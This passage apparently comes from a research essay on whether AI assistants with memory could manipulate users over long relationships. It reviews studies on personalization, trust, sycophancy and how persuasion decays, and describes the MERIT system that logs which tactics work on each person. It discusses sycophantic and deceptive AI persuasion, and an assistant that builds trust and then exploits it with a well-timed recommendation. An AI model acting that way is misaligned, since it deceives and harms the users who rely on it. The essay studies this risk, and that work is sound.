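With Llama 3.3 70B making the predictions, the profile raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model found. It can rise just because a model predicts success more often. The AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, and guessing gives 0.5. The profile raised the AUC only from 0.65 to 0.68. For GPT-4o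 mini, the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.63.

A long personal history helped these models only a little in predicting what would change someone's mind, and only when they used it carefully. General summaries of the whole history, which are closer to an assistant's memory, lowered the F1 score for two of the three predicting models. Profiles of age, occupation and similar details did worse than the trained profiles. The posts that helped one model had almost nothing in common with those that helped another. If a person's history contained clear clues to what persuades them, one would expect the helpful posts to be more similar across models.

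These results may not carry over to assistants. People who post on ChangeMyView have invited strangers to argue with them, and their histories consist of public comments. An assistant can also see how a user responded to its earlier advice, which Reddit histories don't show. If it could predict that user's reactions even slightly better than chance, it could draft several replies and send the most promising one, as some of the political chatbots described earlier did.

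### Memories that are wrong, old or about someone else

The assistant's picture of the user may be wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed it is correct. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare ChatGPT's memory entries with the conversations they came from. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from what the user had said and 14% as reasonable inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, although some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a safe guess, but the same reasoning could turn a question about a neighbour's dementia into a memory that the user's father has dementia.

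An accurate note can also become false. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Thurrott, OpenAI admitted that saved memories "often became stale" and could contradict one another. Woodward warns that Gemini may miss relationship changes such as divorces, or may infer from hundreds of golf course photos that someone loves golf when he only goes there for his son. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* adds that on shared accounts, one person's job search can influence the advice another receives.

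Such mistakes can make tailoring fail, as wrong facts did in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Even a correct memory can annoy people if the assistant uses it clumsily. Brian Del Rosario told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a planned trip. It then attributed his busy schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce. Personalization this obvious is unlikely to manipulate anyone for long, because the user can see what the assistant is doing and object.

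Errors that the user doesn't notice are more worrying. The same article describes someone who mentions money worries in passing and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot steers her towards better-paid jobs instead of ones that would suit her, and she never learns why. The error influences her decision even though the chatbot isn't using her personal information skilfully, and it is hard to correct. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalized reply, but OpenAI says the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

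Users can edit the memories an assistant stores about them, and newer systems try to keep those memories up to date. Both the edits and the updates improve the assistant's advice, but they would also give a manipulator a more accurate picture of the user. Del Rosario used separate chatbots for separate parts of his life so that no single one had all his information. He still uses memory, though. After his mother's death and his divorce, a chatbot is sometimes the only one with the full picture, and he told the reporter, "It feels good to be seen, even if it is by an AI chatbot."

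## How repeated conversations change closeness, trust and reliance

People usually look to friends to feel "seen." If a chatbot can also make them feel this way, they may become more willing to follow its recommendations, which would give a manipulator an opportunity that no debater has.

In 1973, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, the standard account of how people become close. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this theory, bonds form as two people tell each other more, in breadth (more subjects, in more detail) and in depth (more intimate matters). Applied to an assistant, the theory suggests that a user who confides in it comes to feel close to it, trusts it more as a result, and then accepts its advice more readily. By the autumn, the woman with the job offer might hear "I would turn it down"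 as the opinion of a friend who knows her.

Any step in this chain could fail. People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they don't feel close to the stranger and will never meet again. Someone can be fond of a friend and still ignore the friend's views on money. Causation could also run the other way, with people confiding in an assistant because they already trust it. The theory also describes an exchange between two people, and an assistant has no secrets of its own to tell, though developers can make it talk as if it did.

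### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study separate from the company's experiments on harmful manipulation, 992 people talked with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. All participants had first filled in a long survey about their personality, life events and interests.

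The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the assistant. The survey version had a summary of the person's survey answers. The memory version had a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the researchers updated this summary overnight. The control version had neither summary and started afresh every day.

Closeness rose in all three groups, by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first conversation and the fifth. Ratings of the assistant's competence and usefulness rose almost as fast. People's willingness to accept and act on its advice rose more slowly, by 0.08 points per session. People also said their conversations were becoming more intimate.

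Personal information made almost no difference to closeness. The average rating was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey summary, and chance could easily produce differences this small. People apparently revealed more to the assistant that remembered them. The number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the difference between the two groups' averages fell just short of significance (P = 0.052). If memory does increase disclosure, it did so here without a detectable increase in closeness, which fits poorly with the idea that disclosure creates closeness.

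The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the changes over time, because the study randomised only which version of the assistant each person used. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that talked with the model just once or not at all. They also analysed only people who finished all five sessions, which excluded about one in ten of those who started. People who disliked the assistant may have been more likely to leave.

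After the last session, participants had to suggest alternative uses for a household item. The AI offered ideas, some of them impossible, and the researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group did, so memory did not detectably increase over-reliance. It did accept more of the plausible ideas, about half an idea more on average (P = 0.027). This is a difference of 0.17 standard deviations (d = 0.17), and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for the number of comparisons they made.

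For an ordinary user, accepting more good ideas and no more bad ones would be an improvement. That result is less reassuring about manipulation, because a manipulator's suggestions can be plausible. The woman couldn't dismiss "Turn the job down" as absurd, the way participants could dismiss a bad idea for a household item.

### Resistance to an assistant that seems to know too much

On the first day, people with either personalized version were less willing to take its advice than people in the control group, by 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 for the survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may have been reactance, the resistance people feel when an attempt to influence them seems to intrude on their freedom. A new acquaintance who said "I know how you get about your sister" would seem presumptuous, though a friend of ten years could say it.

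This explanation doesn't fit the first day, when the memory version had nothing to remember and so couldn't have put people off by knowing too much. But the memory and survey versions both had instructions on how to personalize their replies, which the control version lacked. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference. They look like the better explanation, since the memory version met almost as much resistance as the survey version. If participants had felt intruded upon, they might also have found the personalized versions creepier than the control, but they didn't find either one significantly creepier.

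The researchers' estimates imply that the survey group's shortfall halved over the following days, to about 0.19 points by the fifth session, while the memory group's was still about 0.26. This could mean that people get used to an assistant that knows things about them. If so, reactance would protect new users better than long-standing users, whom an assistant knows most about.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

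Five days may be too short for a relationship to form, or closeness may depend more on how an assistant behaves than on what it knows. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how hard the model tried to befriend them.

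The researchers controlled the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a type of behaviour. They replaced the activity a at one layer of the model with a + λv, where v is the vector and λ is the dose they chose. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually "disclosed" things about itself. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each person talked to the model at one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also randomly decided whether people discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations.

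Compared with relationship-avoiding models (negative λ), relationship-seeking ones (positive λ) increased people's sense that the AI understood them by 10.3 points out of 100. They increased people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6.0 points, but reliance by only 2.7 and comfort with sharing personal thoughts by 2.5. The reliance questions covered whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Reliance grew much less than the sense of being understood, so feeling understood doesn't seem to lead readily to reliance.

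Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5, and people liked the most effusive model less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

The subject of conversation affected reliance much more than the model's warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and 6.7 points higher on comfort with disclosure than people who discussed policy. Some of this is unsurprising, since a debate about British policy gives people little advice to act on. But it is harder to explain by subject alone why the gap in reliance widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and why the gap in comfort with disclosure more than doubled.

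People's attachment to the AI didn't track how much they enjoyed talking to it. In the first conversation, they found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. People also felt less understood over time, by an average of 1.7 points a week across all the models. Yet sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week, mainly because of the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, although their pay was fixed and they could have left.

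For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while their liking for the AI fell. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models, with one additional case for every 23 people who used one instead of a relationship-avoiding model. The researchers compare it to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Noggle's list of manipulative tactics includes threatening to withdraw one's friendship, which can only work on someone who would mind losing it. Some participants apparently came to mind losing the AI after four weeks of short conversations.

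Memory again had little effect. People noticed it, rating the AI's apparent memory of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. Memory made them see the AI slightly more as a friend and less as a tool (3 points), but mostly didn't change their attachment to it. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it as considerably more personalized than the others did (13 points), so people can apparently mistake a warm manner for familiarity.

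### Agreement as a substitute for familiarity

Agreeing with people is another way to make them feel understood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,364 Americans over three weeks. One group used no AI. The rest had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that supported their views, one that stayed neutral, or one that challenged them. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and deleted the chat history after every conversation.

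People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the others, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. It grew more slowly with the neutral version. People with the sycophantic version were also more inclined to act on its advice, but feeling understood was the only response to the conversations that increased over time.

These results complicate the hypothesis, because the three trials disagree about what happens as people go on talking with an AI.

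| Trial | Schedule | Feeling close or understood | Willingness to use the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 conversations in five days | Rose | Rose slightly |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Rose slightly with the sycophantic and neutral versions | Didn't rise |
| Kirk and colleagues | About 20 conversations in four weeks | Fell | Emotional topics pulled further ahead of policy topics |

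Kirk and colleagues first asked about feeling understood at the end of the first week, so they would have missed an early rise like the one in the five-day trial. An early rise followed by a slow decline would fit both of those trials, but not the three-week trial, where the feeling was still growing at the end. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues used an older and less capable model (Llama 3.1 70B), or because half their participants were arguing about policy. Either way, people can apparently feel better understood by an assistant from week to week without becoming more willing to follow its advice.

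Repeated conversations might still increase an assistant's influence by making people less inclined to turn to friends and family. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic conversation, they felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26) and expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic version came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice than people with the neutral version.

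Friends and relatives are the nearest thing most users have to the opponent in a debate. If the woman with the job offer stops asking her sister or colleagues what they think, nobody argues against the assistant's case for staying, and that case becomes more influential without becoming more convincing. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The differences were small, and people with the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, though they found that time slightly less satisfying.

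Akbulut and colleagues found a similar shift in the control and memory groups, but not in the survey group. After five days, participants in the first two groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been beforehand. The researchers suggest that an assistant drawing on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, while one that continues yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so competes with people more directly. But that wouldn't explain why the control version, which remembered nothing, had much the same effect as the memory version.

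### Whether trust makes people easier to persuade

People who trust a chatbot more tend to be more influenced by it. In an experiment on charitable giving, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that donations were about €0.97 larger for each additional point of trust in the chatbot and €1.00 larger for each additional point of closeness. These are correlations, and they could arise in several ways even if trust had no effect. Generous people may rate everyone more kindly, including chatbots. Someone who has just given money may also decide that the chatbot was trustworthy.

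A better test is to change how an assistant behaves and see whether people trust it more and are then more persuaded. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people faced a fictional decision, and an assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm and whether it tailored its arguments to the user's context. Trust again predicted persuasion and reliance, but neither warmth nor tailoring increased persuasion through trust. The neutral assistant that ignored the user's context was the most persuasive of the four versions.

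Evidence from conversations between people doesn't support the hypothesis any better. In an experiment with video conversations, high-quality listening did not increase persuasion, even though it should make someone feel understood. In *Sensed but Not Told*, the AI's emotional language changed trust but did not consistently change donations. All of these experiments are short, so they can't rule out that warmth increases persuasion after months.

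Trust in an AI can form within minutes. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an AI for three to five minutes. The researchers told the AI to take one side, which might or might not be the participant's. People found an AI that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personality had much less effect, and introverts trusted an introverted AI less than an extroverted one. An assistant that has learned someone's opinions could use this effect by agreeing with them on most things before trying to change their mind about one. Eder and colleagues did not test that sequence.

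Warmth and agreement may build trust, but people also trust advisers who have been right before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closest to testing whether an assistant can build this trust and then exploit it. Participants answered reasoning questions and discussed five of them with an AI, each in a separate conversation. In the first four, the AI argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued for a correct or an incorrect answer, and the researchers measured how far it shifted the participant's view.

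In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the final conversation, an assistant that had always been right shifted students' confidence 14 points further than one that had been right half the time (P = 0.026). The most worrying result came from 24 students whose assistant had been right four times and then argued for a falsehood. They moved 46 points towards the false answer on average, compared with 23 points for the 21 students whose assistant had been right only half the time. These groups are too small for a reliable comparison, and the last question was one the student had been especially unsure about. But the results show that people don't necessarily notice when an adviser with a good record starts to mislead them.

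Participants needed feedback to tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones. When they learned the correct answers, they went along with consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a further experiment with feedback, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

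This suggests that, contrary to the account based on social penetration theory, people may not need to grow close to an assistant before they trust it, because they trust it a good deal from the start. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on their health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. If trust starts high, what matters over the following months is whether anything reduces it. An experimenter can reveal the answer to a reasoning puzzle, but a woman who turns down a job on an assistant's advice never finds out how it would have gone, so she may have no reason to trust the assistant less.

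### How people lose trust

A long relationship should give a user more chances to catch her assistant being wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what happens when she does. More than 200 people made a series of decisions with help from an AI that recommended an answer and explained it. Some recommendations were wrong, and for these the researchers had a language model write explanations designed to make them credible.

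Trust fell gradually when people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and it recovered after a run of honest ones. But people usually didn't detect the misleading explanations, and they trusted them almost as much as the honest ones. Their trust in any one recommendation depended mainly on the explanation given with it, and little on earlier tasks. Their general trust in AI was about the same after the study as before it. A minority ended up trusting AI less, and a smaller group trusted it more because the misleading explanations had matched their expectations.

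The most effective misleading explanations cited authorities or statistics in a neutral tone and reasoned as an expert in the field would. They didn't resemble the warm, flattering assistant of the earlier experiments, so a user watching for flattery could easily miss them. They worked best on harder questions, in fields such as medicine and business, and with people who already trusted AI highly.

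Experience protects users from an assistant that makes mistakes they can recognise, but less so from manipulation that involves no mistake. The assistant's question about the woman's sister contains no error, so she would have no reason to trust the assistant less next time unless she noticed why it asked when it did.

Users may also notice poor reasons even when they can't check the conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues mention experiments by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. This would limit a clumsy manipulator more than a skilful one.

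### Testing persuasion after trust has formed

Most of these studies measured how close people felt to an AI, how much they said they trusted it, and how willing they were to use advice that wasn't designed to mislead them. None of the three longer trials reports what happened when an assistant deliberately tried to change the mind of someone who had come to trust it over days or weeks. The reasoning experiments did include deliberate deception, but only after four conversations of up to five minutes each, about questions in which participants had no personal stake.

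Kirk and colleagues may already have better evidence. Every week, their participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, in tasks meant to measure the AI's influence on beliefs and behaviour. The researchers assigned warmth and memory at random, so the results could show whether either makes an assistant more persuasive over time. They have reserved those results for a separate paper.

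*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, with the same model in four weekly sessions. Participants rated their trust in language models before each session and reported afterwards how much their opinion had changed. Other researchers could use the published data to check whether people whose trust rose one week changed their minds more the next. However, the sessions were more like a recurring argument than an assistant relationship, because the researchers encouraged participants to challenge the model and told the model to point out fallacies in participants' messages.

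To test the effect of familiarity directly, researchers could have people use an assistant for several weeks, then randomly assign each person to a persuasive conversation with either that assistant or an identical one presented as new. Giving both versions the same notes about the person would isolate the effect of the relationship, and withholding the notes from both would show whether that effect depends on memory. The assistant could argue for something harmless, such as a small donation. The researchers would also need to contact people again months later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, to see whether any effect lasted.

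## Whether influence fades or adds up over many conversations

A judge decides a debate as soon as it ends, so a debater's influence has to last only a few minutes. A user may act on an assistant's advice weeks after receiving it. By then much of its influence may have worn off, but the assistant may also have returned to the subject several times.

### How quickly one conversation wears off

In the follow-up described earlier, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. AI's lead shrank from more than five points to 1.5.

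At the follow-up, AI retained 14% of its effect and the human persuaders retained 5%, although the researchers had reason to expect AI's influence to fade faster. Opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last, and AI's long, rapid messages leave little time to think. Both percentages are uncertain, and the researchers had not published a plan for the follow-up in advance, so the safest reading is that AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' effect. Some of the effect lasted for months, which also suggests that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

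Most of the loss seems to come early. In the 2025 political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after people talked with GPT-4o. If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far less than the 14% in the later study. Either the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, or the two results aren't comparable because the experiments used different models and issues.

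Sheen's (2025) master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed the same people for longer and supports the idea that influence fades quickly at first and then slowly. GPT-3.5 argued for legalising the sale of kidneys in a conversation in which people could reply three times. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The table shows how much further the persuaded group had moved than the control group, in standard deviations (d).

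| Time since the conversation | Participants remaining | Difference from control (d) | Share of the immediate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 632 | 0.42 | 100% |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 33% |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 31% |

The differences at seven and eighteen weeks were not statistically significant, and almost half the participants had dropped out by the end. The eighteen-week figure may be slightly too low, because the test statistic Sheen reports for it implies a difference of about 0.18. Either way, the effect shows no sign of shrinking further between weeks seven and eighteen. In a second experiment, attitude change was larger among people who said they remembered the conversation vividly, but not among those who remembered the argument accurately. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that an assistant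 could revive an old effect by reminding someone of the conversation.

Changes in some beliefs may last longer than changes in opinions about policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and found that their belief was still reduced two months later. The subject may explain the difference. Someone who learns why a claim about the moon landings is false may never hear a good reason to believe it again, whereas someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing the other side in the news. Nobody has tested this explanation by using the same AI on both kinds of belief.

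*Just the Facts* (Costello and Pennycook, 2026) investigated why these conversations work. The conversations still reduced belief when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the whole conversation with a single message written for that person. Larger reductions were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. People would be most likely to endorse an influence that lasts because they learned a relevant fact, so durability alone is not evidence of manipulation.

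### What monthly conversations could add up to

How much influence repeated conversations could have depends on what remains of each one when the next begins. A simple model can show this, although it is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that a user talks with an assistant about the same subject once a month, that each conversation moves her opinion by e points, and that a share r of any movement survives each month. After the first conversation she has moved by e. A month later re remains, and the second conversation brings the total to e + re. After n conversations the total is

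e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹),

which approaches e / (1 − r) as the conversations continue.

If the decay was constant, the ten-month follow-up gives r¹⁰ = 1.9 / 12.9, so r is about 0.826 and the total approaches 5.7e. The one-month follow-up gives an r of about 0.4 and a total of only 1.7e. Even with constant decay, the ten-month estimate is imprecise, since the ends of the confidence interval for the 1.9 points correspond to totals of about 3.4e and 7.8e.

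A curve can also fit both follow-ups if 40% of the effect remains after a month and that remainder then shrinks by about 11% a month. The total then approaches 4.8e, much closer to the higher estimate than the lower one. A rapid early loss therefore doesn't stop influence from building up, because the part that fades slowly is still there when the next several conversations add to it.

If e is 12.9 points, adding a total of 5.7e, or 74 points, would take someone from 50 to 124 on a scale that ends at 100. Gains must therefore shrink as people approach the end of the scale. One way to model this is to assume that each conversation closes the same share of the remaining distance. For someone who starts at 50, a first gain of 12.9 points closes about 26% of the distance to 100, so the last column of the table uses 26% for every conversation.

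| Assumed decay | Left after one month | Left after ten months | Eventual shift with simple addition | Eventual shift if gains shrink near the end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, matching the one-month result | 40% | 0.01% | 22 points | 18 points |
| Fast and then slow, matching both results | 40% | 15% | 62 points | 31 points |
| Constant, matching the ten-month result | 83% | 15% | 74 points | 33 points |

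These figures describe the user's opinion just after the latest conversation and assume that nobody argues the other side between conversations. They range from less than one and a half times to almost six times the effect of a single conversation. The evidence on decay fits the middle row best, but the figures also assume that the effects of separate conversations add up, which the follow-ups can't test.

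### Whether a second conversation adds to the first

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list whether influence fades or adds up over many conversations as a question for future research. Many of their participants had several conversations, but within each study every conversation was about a different proposal. Their results therefore don't show what happens when AI argues for the same proposal with the same person more than once, only what happens when the proposal changes each time.

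The data on claim density suggest that a second conversation would add much less than the first. The fast AI made about three times as many claims as the slow one and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling. If a second conversation consisted entirely of new claims and had the same effect as doubling the length of the first, it would add 2.6 points rather than another 12.9. A third would have to double the total number of claims again to add as much. This extrapolates well beyond the data, which come from single conversations, but it fits the finding in *Beyond One-Way Influence* that people change their position less often as a conversation goes on.

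A month's break could change this, because people forget. An argument that has lost most of its effect may work again when the assistant repeats it, even if repeating it the same evening would have added nothing. Conversations would then restore influence without increasing it. If 40% of the effect survives each month and every conversation brings it back to its original strength, the AI's influence would vary between about 5 and 13 points while the conversations continued. After a single conversation, it was below 2 points by the tenth month. Someone could therefore keep a user's opinion in place without any accumulation of influence.

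How much decay matters also depends on when the person acts. Suppose the woman with the job offer has to reply by Friday, and the assistant argues against the job on Thursday night. Nearly all the effect will still be there when she answers. Her opinion may drift back by the following spring, but the employer will have hired someone else by then. Decay therefore gives very little protection for decisions that are hard to reverse, and an assistant that remembers the deadline needs only one well-timed conversation. Decay gives more protection when people act on an opinion repeatedly or much later, as they do when they vote.

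### Four weekly conversations about one subject

Talk2AI, the Italian project with four weekly sessions described earlier, comes closer to repeated persuasion on one subject. After each ten-turn session, Carrillo and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also asked how much of an imaginary €100 participants would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

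Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analyzed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found that they were mostly stable, typically moving by about 10 points from one week to the next. People who were highly convinced of their initial arguments seldom became much less so, and jumps from one end of a scale to the other were rare. Influence doesn't appear to have built up from week to week.

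But many participants also reported that a conversation had changed their opinion considerably, with ratings between 60 and 90. The two results are compatible because the question asked how much people's opinions had changed, not in which direction. Someone who became more worried about climate change, and better able to say why, could truthfully report a large change while still believing everything she had first written. Adding her four ratings together wouldn't give her total change either, because some of one week's change may have reversed before the next.

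Trust in language models was the best predictor of self-reported change. More agreeable and more extraverted people also tended to report more change, as did people who enjoyed demanding thought more. Together, the measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in reported change. Allowing for other lasting differences between individuals raised this to 55%, so some people apparently reported large changes week after week and others hardly any. These results don't establish the title's claim that only susceptible people can be persuaded. Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the reported change came from the AI, and people who trust a model may be more willing to credit it with changing their minds.

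Carrillo and colleagues also assumed that trust had the same influence every week. Their analysis therefore leaves open whether growing trust makes later conversations more persuasive, which is the question that matters most for a long relationship.

The researchers encouraged participants to challenge the model and told the model to point out fallacies, so the sessions were closer to a recurring argument than to an assistant relationship. They also told the model never to let the user change the subject, but did not give it a position to argue for. Participants looking for mistakes may have held their opinions more firmly than users seeking help would have. But only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions, and those who did may have been unusually receptive.

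The model probably had no access to earlier sessions. Carrillo and colleagues list the instructions that the software added to participants' messages, but mention no text from previous weeks. If each session started afresh, the model could not build on an argument that had worked or avoid one that had failed. Participants could remember earlier sessions, which gave them an advantage over the model that users of an assistant with memory don't have. Talk2AI is therefore weak evidence against influence adding up in a long relationship, though it shows that repetition alone doesn't reliably weaken people's resistance.

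*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), another month-long experiment, found that participants' agreement with an AI during their conversations rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week. Nearly all of the increase came in the first two weeks. Signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%, while questions that probed the AI's claims became somewhat more common and then slightly less so. The AI was meant to help people recognise misinformation, so they may have agreed more often because they had found it useful. If so, they would be easier to inform, but also easier to mislead if the AI later gave them false information.

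### Resistance to a persuader people have got to know

People can also grow more resistant to a persuader, and in one study this happened within a single sitting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. During each question, a persuader chatted with them and argued for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. Quiz takers and human persuaders both earned more if they did well. The quiz takers knew that the persuader might be an AI and might not be helpful.

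Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude had a larger advantage when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone were correct 70.2% of the time, and Claude's deceptive arguments lowered this to 55.1%.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, which would leave four points by the tenth. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about seven points ahead and had lost its whole lead by the end. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

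People became less likely to follow Claude mainly on questions where it argued for a wrong answer. On those questions, the likelihood fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz. It didn't fall significantly when Claude argued for the right answer. Tiredness with Claude doesn't explain this difference, since it would have made people less willing to follow Claude in both cases.

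Liu, Salvi and colleagues think that people learned to discount the AI after noticing that it was wrong. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while it argued for a wrong one, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Part of this difference may reflect people's knowledge, since someone who knows enough to spot one wrong answer is likely to spot others. But the same calculation for human persuaders showed almost no change (60.0% and 59.1%), which suggests that people judged the AI more harshly for arguing for a wrong answer. The AI's style may also have contributed, because people may resist a pattern once they recognise it as a sales technique. When the researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive turns of phrase, it found far more in the AI persuaders' messages than in the humans'.

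The quiz lasted only ten questions, rather than several months. Because every question was about something new, it measured resistance to a persuader rather than to a particular message. Half the advice was wrong, so people had far more chances to notice bad advice than they would with a normal assistant. An assistant that gave good advice on recipes, budgets and emails and misled its user only about the job would give the user very little evidence against it. Since people in the quiz kept following the AI when it was right, honest help on other subjects might preserve the influence such an assistant needed for its one dishonest recommendation.

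### Recording what works on each person

Memory could make repeated persuasion more effective if the assistant used it to learn from its failures. Most memory systems store facts about a user, but the one in *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also stores how the user responds to persuasion. The paper's setting is yearly car insurance renewals, where a sales agent meets the same customer repeatedly.

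MERIT keeps four kinds of notes about each customer: what happened in earlier conversations, how receptive and trusting she seemed, which persuasive strategies succeeded, and what concessions she made when negotiating. To learn from past conversations, it writes three possible replies at each turn, and a second model scores them. MERIT saves the best reply in a library for that customer, along with an explanation of why it worked. In a later conversation, it adds the relevant notes and explanations to the model's instructions. In principle, then, anyone who can store text and write instructions could build something similar around an existing assistant.

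Kirti and colleagues report that MERIT outperformed other systems with memory on every measure they used. Its replies scored 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with one underlying model and 4.74 with another. The comparison suggests that notes about what has persuaded someone help a persuader more than notes only about that person's life.

However, the customers are simulated. The researchers created 60 fictional people, each with a type of customer profile, a dominant personality trait and an income level, and generated 643 conversations covering 2015 to 2025. A language model wrote most of the text, though human annotators wrote some of the customers' lines and checked the conversations. The software that produced the conversations also recorded which strategies had worked with each fictional customer and favoured them in later conversations. A system that looks for such patterns was therefore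 likely to find them, whether or not real people are as consistent. The scores measure how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether anyone would have bought the policy.

MERIT thus shows that developers can build an assistant that records its user's weak points, but it doesn't show that the record would help the assistant influence a real person. With the woman in the job example, such a system might note that she gave way both times it mentioned her sister, and bring up her sister again. Unlike a simulated customer, she could talk to a friend about the conversations or wonder afterward why the subject keeps coming up.

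## Whether skill learned in debate would be used to manipulate users

MERIT's sales agent had a reason to note what worked on each customer, because its task was to sell insurance. An assistant has no such task unless someone gives it one or training leaves it with something similar. The fear that a model trained in debate would go on to manipulate the people it advises therefore depends on three claims:

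1. Debate training makes a model better at changing minds generally, and not only at winning debates.
2. A long relationship makes this skill more effective.
3. Something leads the deployed model to use the skill on its users in ways they wouldn't endorse.

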